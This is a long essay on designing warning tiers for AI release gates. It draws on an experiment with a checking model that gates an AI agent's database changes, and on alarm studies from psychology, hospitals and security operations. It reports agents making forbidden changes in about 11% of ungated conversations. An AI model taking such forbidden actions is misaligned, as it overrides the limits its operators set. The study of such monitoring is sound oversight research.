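Im also tested what happens when a pipeline responds to the same warning in different ways. The gates in this experiment act on single actions by an agent, such as cancelling a booking, instead of on a release, but the choice is similar. A second model checks each change that the agent wants to make to the database. There were four conditions:

- no check
- the checking model records its objection and the change goes ahead
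- the agent hears the objection and gets up to two more attempts, after which its last attempt goes ahead
- the agent gets the same extra attempts, but if the last one also fails, the gate blocks the change and hands the conversation to a person

The agents worked through 90 tasks in every condition, with two different models and three repetitions, for a total of 2,160 conversations.

Recording a warning cannot by itself prevent a bad change. The agent never receives the warning and the change goes ahead, so any difference in outcomes from having no check would be due to chance. The record is useful only if somebody reads it later and acts on it.

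Without a gate, the agents made forbidden changes in 60 of 540 conversations (11.1%). The rate was 19.3% for the airline and 0.8% for the retailer. Im's statistical tests compared having no gate with having one that blocks, and found no significant difference. The tests do not measure the effect of correction by itself. On the airline tasks, the smaller model made a forbidden change only without the gate in 11 matched pairs of conversations, and only with the gate in four. For the larger model, each count was nine.

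Blocking may even have done harm with the larger model on the retail tasks. Im checked whether the agent made a change when the task called for one and made none when it didn't. The agent got this right only without the gate in 17 pairs, and only with the gate in four. That difference would be statistically significant on its own, but it isn't after correction for the experiment's eight comparisons.

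A possible reason, based on the conversations, is that the checking model saw only a shortened record, with the first 800 characters of each recent message. In one conversation, the status of the customer's order began at character 950. The checking model rejected a legitimate change five times because it could not confirm the status, and the gate then ended the conversation. In another, the shortened record left out the messages in which the customer had proved their identity, and the agent gave up after three rejections. The log shows that conversation as completed with no block, although the customer did not get the cancellation and return they had asked for. Im confirmed the fault in these two conversations but did not measure how much of the overall pattern it explains.

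The checking model could make the same mistakes when the pipeline only recorded its objections, but those mistakes did not affect customers. This is a good argument for running a new check in record-only mode first, as Zeloni and colleagues allow. Someone has to read the log before the check starts blocking releases, though. In this case, reading a few dozen rejections might have been enough to reveal the fault.

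### What the company keeps on file

An approval should apply only to the version that the reviewer saw. Tuan and Sanyal propose a signed certificate that becomes invalid if the code, model version or set of rules changes. It would record the agent's permitted scope, the test scenarios, the results, the verdict and the time, but it has no field for who approved a "Conditional" agent or why. The company could later prove that its agent had scored 92%, but it would need another record to explain why the operator approved it.

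In Bousetouane's reports, a serious finding caps an agent's score, so the score can stay the same while the team makes progress on everything else. Each report therefore gives the score with and without the cap and identifies the finding that triggered it.

Im suggests recalculating the results for each new build and sending people only the cases whose result has changed. This would save a lot of work, because nobody would have to approve the same harmless case every week. But if a reviewer wrongly approves a failure, it won't come back for review as long as the agent keeps failing in the same way. A team that adopts this idea should probably also send reviewers a few old cases at random.

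### How ordinary software teams handled warnings

Software developers faced this choice well before AI agents. SonarQube, a widely used code-quality tool, once let teams set both a warning threshold and an error threshold for a condition in a release gate. Version 7.6 removed the warnings and left only pass and fail, so teams now have to decide whether a condition is important enough to fail the gate.

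Google kept some of its warnings but changed where developers see them. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) describes the company's experience with programs that search code for likely bugs without running it. During a dedicated week in 2009, engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from one such program. They filed bug reports for 44% but fixed only 16%. Many of the bugs were real, but not important enough for anyone to fix.

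Google later turned its most reliable checks into compile errors. Warnings from other checks appear during code review, while the author is still working on the code and a colleague is about to read it. A check qualifies for code review only if developers take useful action on more than 90% of its warnings, so a correct warning still counts against the check if developers ignore it.

A team with an AI release gate could apply a similar test to its holds. If a check almost always leads engineers to fix something, the team could let it block releases. If engineers nearly always approve the version unchanged, the team should change the check's threshold or stop using it to hold releases.

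## How people respond to warnings that are often wrong

Engineers who approve nearly every version a gate holds may be careless, but they may also be right if most of those versions have no real problem. The precision of a gate's warnings, meaning the share that point to a real problem, depends on how common real problems are as well as on how good the gate is.

Suppose a team makes 1,000 releases, and 50 of them (5%) have a real defect. The gate warns on 90% of the defective releases and 20% of the sound ones. The team gets 45 correct warnings and 190 false ones, so only about 19% of its warnings are right. Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

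precision = hd / (hd + f(1 − d)),

where d is the share of releases with a defect, h is the share of those that trigger a warning, and f is the share of sound releases that trigger one. If the developers improve and only 1% of their releases have a defect, the same gate gives 9 correct warnings and 198 false ones, and its precision falls to about 4%.

Now suppose the team goes back to a 5% defect rate and splits the warnings in two. The worst scores block the release and the rest get a middle verdict. If 30 of the defective releases and 19 of the sound ones have scores bad enough to block, the verdicts look like this:

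| Verdict | Defective releases | Sound releases | Share with a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 30 | 19 | 61% |
| Middle | 15 | 171 | 8% |
| Pass | 5 | 760 | 0.7% |

The middle verdict is right less than half as often as the original warning was. This is hard to avoid because the 19% was an average over all 235 warnings, and if the gate works at all, the releases with the worst scores include more than their share of real defects. Removing those releases leaves a group in which a smaller share of warnings are correct. If the team also lowers the bar for a warning to catch the last five defects, the middle group will include many more sound releases, and that share will fall further.

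Warnings with a precision of 8% can still be useful. In the earlier cost example, which assumed perfect reviewers, a review was worthwhile whenever a system had more than a 2% chance of being unsafe. But at 8% precision only about one in twelve flagged systems is unsafe, so reviewers have to stay just as careful after many cases in which they find nothing wrong.

### Ignoring alarms and answering them late

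The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond less to alarms after repeated false ones. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied it by threatening people with an electric shock. Three warnings in a row came before the shock, and people had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding computer task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate roughly to the percentage of true alarms, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% took an all-or-nothing approach. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation with the same number of students and the same alarm rates,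 reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also changed response rates, but only modestly.

Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone with no other information. If 25% of alarms are true and a person answers a random quarter of them, they catch a quarter of the real problems and make the right decision 62.5% of the time. Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time, and answering every alarm would catch every problem. Which of those two is better depends on how much harm a missed problem does, but a random mixture never beats both. A reviewer who properly examines one held release in four, chosen by how busy the day is, is using the same poor strategy.

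People may also respond late to an alarm. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, measured how quickly people turned from a tracking task to respond to a warning. Responses were fast when most warnings were true and mostly slow when few were. When the share of true warnings was in between, the responses split into fast and slow groups. This pattern was close to the best possible strategy given the bonuses and penalties, so a slow response isn't necessarily a lapse of attention.

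A late response to a warning can still catch a defect if the release pipeline waits for a person, but it may be no more useful than no response if the pipeline continues by default.

### When people can check

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product, about six a minute. When a red light signalled a possible fault, the student could send the container for rework or let it pass. The system always flagged 80% of faulty containers and 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only the share of faulty containers, from about 5% to 82%, which raised the alarm's precision (the share of its warnings that were correct) from 10% to 90%. They told the students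 this precision, so not knowing it can't explain the results.

In the first experiment, the students had no information except the light. By the second half, they responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% of alarms were correct, and to nearly all of them when 70% or more were correct. Individual students differed widely. Among the 35 whose alarms were correct half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of their alarms, 16 answered some, and three answered practically all.

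In the second experiment, students could open an image that showed for certain whether the container was faulty. Checking the image took about eight seconds, and the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, students checked most of them and made the right decision on 98%. Checking left less time for their other work. In the three groups with the least precise alarms, students completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

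Making the check take 14 seconds changed little, but adding a third task had a larger effect. When only 10% of alarms were correct, students went back to ignoring most of them, although the quick check was still available. When 30% were correct, checking was still the most common response.

For a release team, this suggests that false warnings do the most damage when reviewers are overloaded. Reviewers who can open the failed cases quickly and have time to read them may keep checking even if 90% of holds are false, but those who have to fit reviews around a full schedule probably won't.

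Students were also quick to lose confidence in the green light. In the second experiment, they left green-light containers unchecked when 2% of them were faulty, but checked about 40% of them when 7% were faulty. This is an argument for a wide middle band, because moving doubtful releases out of the pass group makes a pass more trustworthy, though it also causes more false holds.

### Adding a middle level

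Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed "likelihood alarms" in 1988. These alarms have several levels, each with a different chance of being right, so that people can save their effort for the more likely problems. Their experiment had only four participants, and the extra levels helped them handle the alarms only when the main task was hard.

Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, had 30 students do flight-related tasks while monitoring two engines. Each student spent half an hour with each of two alarm systems. Each system gave 100 alarms, 18 of them true. One used the same signal for every alarm. The other gave 84 low-level alarms, 5% of them true, and 16 high-level alarms, 88% of them true. To respond, students had to leave the main task and look up the engine readings, which is fairly similar to reviewing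 a held release.

With two alarm levels, students investigated 80% of the true alarms, up from 56%, and only 27% of the false ones, down from 54%. However, four of the 18 real faults came with low-level alarms. Bustamante and Bliss don't report responses to each level separately, but their totals are consistent with students investigating nearly every high-level alarm and about a quarter of the low-level ones. In that case, students would have missed about three of those four faults.

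Under the experiment's scoring, students were right to neglect the low alarm level. Ignoring a true alarm lost a student three points, but investigating was worthwhile only if the alarm had more than a one-in-seven chance of being true. A release team that considers a missed defect much worse than this scoring implies can't expect reviewers to act accordingly unless the reviewers' own incentives reflect that.

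Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, used the chemical plant with 44 students, who could not check the containers. All three alarm systems gave 68 alerts per 100 containers, but divided them differently:

| System | Alert | Number | Precision | Alerts that students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single alarm | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
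| Alarm and warning | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Alarm and two warnings | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made fewer mistakes with a yellow warning than with the single alarm, and fewer still with two kinds of warning, because they made fewer needless repairs. The number of faulty containers they missed did not fall significantly, and the figures in the table may explain why. In the second system, about 15 of the 52 yellow warnings were for faulty containers. Students could not tell which ones, so by ignoring 40 of the warnings they would have missed about 12 of the 15 faulty containers. With the single alarm, they would have missed about 13 of 29.

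With two kinds of warning, students acted on most amber alerts and almost no yellow ones, as if the system had only two outcomes. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) therefore added a single alarm that went off only at the amber level or above, and compared it with the other three systems in an experiment with 60 students. Of its alarms, 69% were correct, and by design it missed about seven of the 30 faulty containers. But its users missed the fewest faults, because they acted on its alarms while users of the other systems ignored many of theirs. The system with one yellow warning did not do significantly better than the sensitive single alarm this time, although its settings were the same as in the earlier study.

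This fits the earlier arithmetic on weak reviewers. If the people who receive a middle verdict cannot tell good cases from bad, a single well-placed limit can work better than having one. A release gate would need a lower limit than this experiment, where the penalty for a missed fault was no greater than for a needless repair. Zirk and colleagues doubt that many designers would accept an alarm they know will miss faults, since they could be held responsible for the consequences.

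### Checking makes the middle level useful

The most favourable result comes from Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*. They gave 60 participants either the single alarm or the version with a yellow warning, and let half of each group check the containers. In the yellow-warning group, participants who couldn't check acted on 99% of red alarms and 31% of yellow warnings. Those who could check did so for 92% of yellow warnings and acted directly on most red alarms. Users of the single alarm had to check nearly everything.

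Both groups made equally few mistakes when they could check, but the group with the yellow, middle-level warning got more of their other work done. People treated that warning as an instruction to check, and they followed it because checking was quick and gave a definite answer.

A later pair of studies limits that result. *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* (Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, 2015) found no benefit from graded alarms over a single alarm when checking took more effort. Reading 40 failed conversations takes much more effort than opening an image, so a release team shouldn't count on the same benefit.

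The middle level can also contain the cases that are hardest to judge. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, ran two experiments with 12 student pilots each. The pilots did a tracking task that stood in for flying while watching a display for aircraft that would come within three miles. A middle alert marked aircraft that would pass at about three or four miles, and about half of these were real conflicts. Adding this alert brought no general benefit, and in the first experiment tracking errors were about 7% higher with three levels than with two. Colcombe's dissertation likewise found that three-level alerts did not make up for the drawbacks of a more sensitive alarm.

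Wiczorek and Manzey question whether the system in this experiment was a likelihood alarm, because its levels corresponded to distances. Their objection makes the experiment more interesting for release gates, because the alerts marked marginal cases. When a pilot looked at the display for help, the case looked borderline there too. A reviewer who opens the record of an agent that scores 92% may also find that the evidence is borderline.

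The pilots in the second experiment received more false alerts and, in some conditions, took about a second longer to respond, yet they were better at telling conflicts from safe passes. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that the delay gave the flight paths time to become clearer, though they consider the size of the improvement largely unexplained. Waiting also helps in a release decision if more test results are coming, but not if the case is only sitting in a queue.

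Newer experiments give little reason to expect much from better labels. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, asked people whether images contained more blue or more orange dots, with advice from a program that was right 93% of the time. Its confidence appeared as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a rating or a phrase. The format made little difference, and people always did much worse than if they had combined the advice properly with what they saw. Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, found much the same when comparing graded advice with a plain yes or no.

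*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) tests one explanation from earlier research, the idea that people adjust their standard of evidence in the direction of the advice, but not far enough. Such a reviewer would look only a little harder at a release marked "warn" than at one marked "pass", when the test results justified looking much harder.

### Students are not a release board

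In some respects, these experiments probably overstate how well a middle verdict would work. In the Berlin experiments with yellow warnings, about 30% of containers were faulty, so even the warnings that students ignored most were right 18% of the time. The middle verdict in the release example was right only 8% of the time. The check in the simulated plant also gave a definite answer within seconds, whereas Im's two reviewers often disagreed even when they had complete transcripts.

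Higher stakes could have the opposite effect. A wrong decision cost the students a few cents, while an engineer who approves a dangerous agent may have to explain it to customers and a regulator. Release reviewers can also ask a colleague, order more tests or add a restriction, none of which the students could do. A board that discusses two cases a year is even less like someone who makes 100 decisions in 15 minutes, so the response rates from these experiments shouldn't be used to predict what it will do.

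The Berlin students also differed from release engineers in the feedback they got. During practice, the students heard a sound after each wrong decision, so they quickly learned the consequences of ignoring an alarm. An engineer who wrongly approves a release may not find out for months, and until then the approval looks correct.

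## Medication alerts and bedside alarms in hospitals

Doctors are more like release engineers than the students in the alarm experiments were. They are experts, they often have information about the case that the alarm lacks, and they are responsible for the result. Hospitals have also logged doctors' responses to millions of warnings, mostly from software that checks prescriptions.

### From order to override

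The software compares each new drug order with the patient's allergies and other drugs, and raises an alert if a rule matches. Many rules come from commercial databases that grade drug interactions by severity. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes the system at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore. The software ignored mild interactions, but for intermediate and severe ones a window popped up when the doctor tried to sign the orders. The doctor had to click "Erase Order" or "Override" to continue. All alerts had the same font and colour. Other hospitals require a reason for an override, or show less serious alerts without interrupting the doctor.

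The severity grade of a drug interaction depends heavily on who compiled the database. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* ran the same 130 prescriptions through three databases. One graded 45% of the interactions it found as major and 52% as moderate, while another graded about 5% as major and 74% as moderate. A hospital could therefore change the size of its middle tier considerably just by switching databases.

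### How often doctors override alerts

In *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Newer reviews of drug interaction alerts give similar figures. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (2025), O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed reviewed 44 studies and estimated an average override rate of 79.8%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) reports a rate of 90%, based on 16 studies.

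Severity doesn't always make much difference to how often doctors override alerts. In one study from the 2006 review, doctors overrode 89% of high-level interaction alerts, 96% of medium-level ones and 85% of low-level ones. In another, they overrode only 27% of alerts for serious overdoses and 53% of alerts for lesser ones. Doctors may have followed overdose alerts more often because the remedy, a lower dose, is obvious.

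Override rates also miss some of what doctors do after dismissing an alert. A doctor might dismiss a warning and then reduce the dose an hour later. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, found three studies that measured acceptance both from clicks and from patients' charts. Acceptance rates were 18%, 26% and 40% from clicks, but 47%, 41% and 66% from charts. A release team that counts only "approve" clicks would similarly miss problems that engineers fix after approving a release, although those fixes may be made in live use.

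### Which overrides are mistakes

An override is appropriate if the doctor had a good reason, for example that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, many of which had experts check overrides against patients' records. The experts judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The range was 63% to 100% for allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. Experts within the same study usually agreed, so the wide range probably comes from differences between the alerts and between the studies' criteria. A hospital where doctors override 90% of alerts could therefore have mostly appropriate overrides or mostly inappropriate ones.

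*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) reports a typical result, with 68% of 496 overrides in primary care judged appropriate. Harm after an override seems to be uncommon. Three studies in the 2006 review found adverse events after 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overrides. Two of them also assessed whether the events were preventable. One found preventable events after 0.8% of overrides, and the other found none.

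Many alerts are correct but need no action. Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025) checked 647 alerts at a German hospital and found that 83% had correct content (*Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*). But in *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only about one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit, so doctors are right to override most such alerts. One in eleven is close to the 8% precision of the middle verdict in the earlier release example.

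### Promising to monitor

Doctors who override a drug interaction alert often say that they will monitor the patient. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found this to be the most common reason at a Saudi hospital where doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. Such an override is like a conditional release, because the drug is given on condition that somebody watches for problems. But Hussain and colleagues cite a study that found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of the cases where the prescriber had promised it. The software did not check whether the monitoring took place. An engineer who clears a hold by promising to "monitor after launch" could also forget, so the team should set up the monitoring before the release.

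Monitoring can be the right response to an alert if doctors actually do it. *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes*, a 2026 hospital study, examined alerts about drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Doctors mostly responded by ordering an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Within seven days of the alert, they had ordered an ECG or changed the treatment in 92% of cases on the geriatric ward and 81% on the orthopaedic ward. They changed the drugs of only three of the 154 patients, and those three had ECGs showing a serious abnormality.

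About 2% of these alerts led to a changed prescription. But they seem to have prompted ECGs, and getting somebody to run another test is what a middle verdict should do when a result is inconclusive. Some patients would probably have had an ECG anyway, and the study suggests that doctors missed chances to switch others to safer drugs.

### A hospital with tiers and a hospital without

Paterno and colleagues (2009) ran the hospital study that most resembles a test of a three-way release gate. They compared drug interaction alerts for inpatients at two hospitals, only one of which tiered its alerts by severity. The most severe alerts there were hard stops, which doctors could not override, whereas doctors at the other hospital could override even the most severe alerts. *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006), an earlier study of outpatient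 practices, describes the two lower levels of such a scheme. Doctors must give a reason to override a level 2 alert, while a level 3 alert only provides information.

| Severity of the interaction | Alerts accepted with tiers | Alerts accepted without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% (hard stop) | 34% |
| Moderate | 29% | 10% |

The 100% acceptance rate is weak evidence of doctors' judgement, because they had no choice. The moderate alerts are more informative because doctors could override them at both hospitals. Doctors accepted these almost three times as often at the hospital with tiered alerts. A slide on these results, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, suggests that doctors there had less alert fatigue because fewer alerts interrupted them.

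That explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it. The hospitals weren't randomly assigned to their systems, and they may have differed in their patients, doctors' habits or other software. With only one hospital of each kind, any of these differences could look like an effect of tiers. Tiering also combines several changes, such as hard stops for the worst cases and fewer interruptions for minor ones, and the comparison can't show which mattered. Even with tiers, doctors overrode 71% of moderate alerts.

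Other studies are less encouraging. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* contrasts Paterno's result with an outpatient study in which a higher severity grade raised acceptance only a little. Hussain and colleagues compared designs across 39 articles and did not find that tiering raised acceptance. I expect tiers to help most when the lowest level stops interrupting people, as in Paterno's scheme, and to help little when they only add a coloured label.

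### Removing the middle tier

Bayview took the opposite approach in January 2014 and turned off its intermediate interaction alerts, leaving only the severe ones. The study of this change compares the five months before with the five months after. The share of drug orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the share of those orders that doctors erased rose from 5.3% to 7.4%. To see which alert a doctor was responding to, the researchers also looked separately at orders with a single alert:

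| Type of alert | Before: accepted / shown | After: accepted / shown |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 398 / 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 / 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 1,429 / 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 / 23,290 (7.7%) |
| Drug allergy | 486 / 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 / 2,199 (17.9%) |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9%, but doctors may not have changed their behaviour. If both periods had the same number of severe alerts, the other 14,756 alerts in the earlier period were intermediate. If doctors had also accepted 3.9% of severe alerts in that period, they would have accepted 223 of the intermediate ones, or 1.5%. Removing the intermediate alerts would then account for the whole increase. The researchers could not separate the two grades in the earlier data, and they acknowledge that acceptance of severe alerts might not have changed.

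The other alerts are a better test of alert fatigue because the hospital did not change them. If fewer interruptions had made doctors more attentive, they should have accepted more of these alerts. Instead, acceptance stayed the same for duplicate-drug alerts and fell for allergy alerts. The change was still worth something because it spared doctors thousands of interruptions.

A release team that drops its middle verdict should expect the same statistical effect. The share of holds and blocks that lead to a fix will probably rise because the weakest warnings are gone. To find out whether engineers have become more careful, the team would have to compare how engineers respond to the same kind of warning before and after the change.

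### Turning a warning into a block

Strom and colleagues (2010) ran a randomized trial at two Philadelphia hospitals of a much stronger alert for prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can interact dangerously with it. Nearly 2,000 clinicians received either a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless they took extra steps, or the hospitals' existing pharmacist intervention. According to Penn Medicine, the clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for the two drugs, 342 of which triggered alerts.

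A response counted as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the other group. Few design changes in this field have had such a large effect on prescribing.

But the university's ethics board ended the trial after about six months because the hard stop had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately, two with the antibiotic and two with warfarin. According to Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?*, Strom said that the alert worked extremely well but "actually hurt people".

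If the hard-stop group had responded like the other group, about 26 of its 194 alerts would have succeeded, so the hard stop changed roughly 85 more orders and caused four delays. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how many of those 85 patients the combination would have harmed, which the response measure doesn't capture. The hard stop was also less strict than the one in Paterno's study, since clinicians still reordered the drug after 43% of alerts. Similar delays could occur without showing up in a 100% acceptance rate.

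In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom advises using hard alerts "extremely judiciously", only where no exception is ever justified. His example is isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, prescribed to a pregnant woman. Leaked passwords might be a comparable case for a release gate. Most other blocks need a quick override, because delay can also do harm. If an agent in live use is giving customers dangerous advice and the gate blocks the corrected version because it responds slowly, the dangerous version stays in use.

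### Repeated warnings

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for alert fatigue, that clinicians have too much information to sort through and that they gradually get used to an alert. The study covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York over three and a half years. They received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

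The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, so a clinician who got six would accept them at about a third of the rate of one who got three. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of patients and visits made no difference. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, which left little room to detect a further decline.

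These are comparisons between clinicians, not an experiment, so clinicians who received more reminders may also differ in other ways. They still suggest that a release team should worry more about how many warnings each version produces, and how many are repeats, than about how many versions an engineer reviews. They also support Im's proposal to show reviewers only the cases whose results have changed.

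Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians grew used to six new reminders. Other evidence is mixed. One study in the 2006 review found that override rates rose from about 50% to 75% over five years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that acceptance stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. Those alerts used genetic test results to warn that patients might break down certain painkillers slowly. Clinicians accepted 70% of alerts for patients in the most affected group and 61% for those in the intermediate group, so people don't necessarily ignore a middle category.

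The patient's history mattered much more than the category. Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts when the patient had taken such painkillers before, and the study's totals imply that they accepted about 96% of the rest. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* found a similar pattern for interaction alerts, where the odds of acceptance were 97% lower if the patient had already received the drug.

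A patient's having tolerated a drug is evidence that it is safe. Release reviewers may reason the same way about a fault already in the live version, and for common harms they will often be right. For rare harms, a few months without incident are much weaker evidence. For example, an agent that never checks customers' identities could run for half a year before a fraudster notices the gap.

### Alarms at the bedside

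Intensive-care monitors produce far more warnings than prescribing software. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm for 461 patients in five intensive-care units in San Francisco over 31 days. Most of the 2,558,760 alarms were silent messages on a screen. The 381,560 audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

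Nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six important heart rhythm disturbances and found that 88.8% were false. Even among the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat, leaving about 12 that might have required treatment.

The monitors had four levels: crisis, warning, advisory and silent message. The hospital had set several alarms at a higher level than the manufacturer's default. Atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, was a silent message by default, but the hospital had made it an advisory with a beep. Drew and colleagues list persistent atrial fibrillation among the causes of excessive alarms and recommend an alarm only when the condition starts or stops. Moving one alarm up a level probably seems cautious to whoever does it, and the noise becomes a problem only after many such decisions.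 A release gate can accumulate too many middle verdicts in the same way if the team adds a "review" check after every incident and never removes one.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms, not nurses' responses, but they describe a patient whose heart stopped after several low-heart-rate alarms that none of the staff on duty recalled hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Newer devices have not solved the problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found mostly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, and staff in some hospitals had deliberately disabled alarms.

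### Fewer alerts, but healthier patients?

Prescribing software often applies the same long time window to every pair of drugs, so it can warn about an interaction after the risk has passed. One way hospitals can cut these low-value alerts is to adjust the window to suit the drugs. *The Impact of Customized Screening Intervals* (2024) studied this change at the University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium. The study measured the number of alerts per 100 prescriptions and did not directly measure patients' health.

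Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured clinical outcomes. The 2024 review that found a 90% override rate also found that override rates stayed high even after hospitals had significantly reduced the number of alerts. So there is good evidence that hospitals can cut alerts, weaker evidence that doctors then pay more attention to the rest, and very little evidence on whether patients benefit.

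It isn't clear that drug interaction alerts help patients. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, combined eight studies with 43,413 patients, seven of them randomized trials. The alerts modestly changed prescribing but did not significantly reduce harmful interactions. The estimate was a 14% reduction in the odds of harm, with a confidence interval from a 44% reduction to a 34% increase, so a worthwhile benefit is still possible.

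*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* is more positive. It covers 69 studies of many kinds of alert, and seven of the ten that measured patient outcomes reported a benefit. Some of its strongest evidence is for alerts that give doctors a specific dose correction for patients with kidney problems. But following an alert can also do harm. In one study, surgical infections rose after the hospital introduced an alert intended to shorten antibiotic treatment around heart surgery.

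Turning alerts off is also risky. *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* (van der Sijs) found that alerts are hard to turn off safely across a whole hospital, because doctors' knowledge varies and so does what departments routinely monitor. For example, an alert that is useless on a ward that tests every patient's blood daily may be essential on a ward that doesn't.

### Sending alerts to a pharmacist

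A hospital can also keep an alert but send it to someone else. Of the alternatives Hussain and colleagues compared, only matching alerts to clinical roles appeared to increase acceptance. One way to do this is to send some alerts to pharmacists, who then advise the doctor.

*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* gives an example of pharmacist review as a second stage after an alert. At a large teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" interaction alerts between 2019 and 2021. Pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides and recommended a change in 3.2% of them. Prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, so about 25 of every 1,000 reviewed overrides led to a change.

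The doctors had ignored the software's warnings about the same patients, but they usually listened to a colleague who had reviewed the case and proposed something specific. A release team could similarly have one person read the failed cases behind every hold and send engineers only the ones that need a fix. That person would have to stay alert through many harmless cases, as the pharmacists did in the other 968. Better rules would reduce the load. At this hospital, one combination of two kinds of blood thinner accounted for half of all the very severe alerts, so refining one rule might have saved the pharmacists much of their work.

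## Alerts in security operations and warnings to software users

Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC) watch an organisation's computers and networks for attacks, and dealing with alerts is their main job. They therefore have more time for each alert than doctors, who see drug alerts while treating patients, but they also get far more alerts.

### From detection rule to closure

A detection rule describes suspicious activity, such as a program reading stored passwords, and triggers an alert when something matches. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) reports more than 28 million alerts in under three years from one large educational institution. Most security operations centers (SOCs) feed alerts and system logs into a central program that combines related alerts and filters out duplicates. The program then gives each remaining alert a severity label, typically from P1 (critical) down to P4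 or P5. No common standard defines these labels, so one company's P2 may be another's P3.

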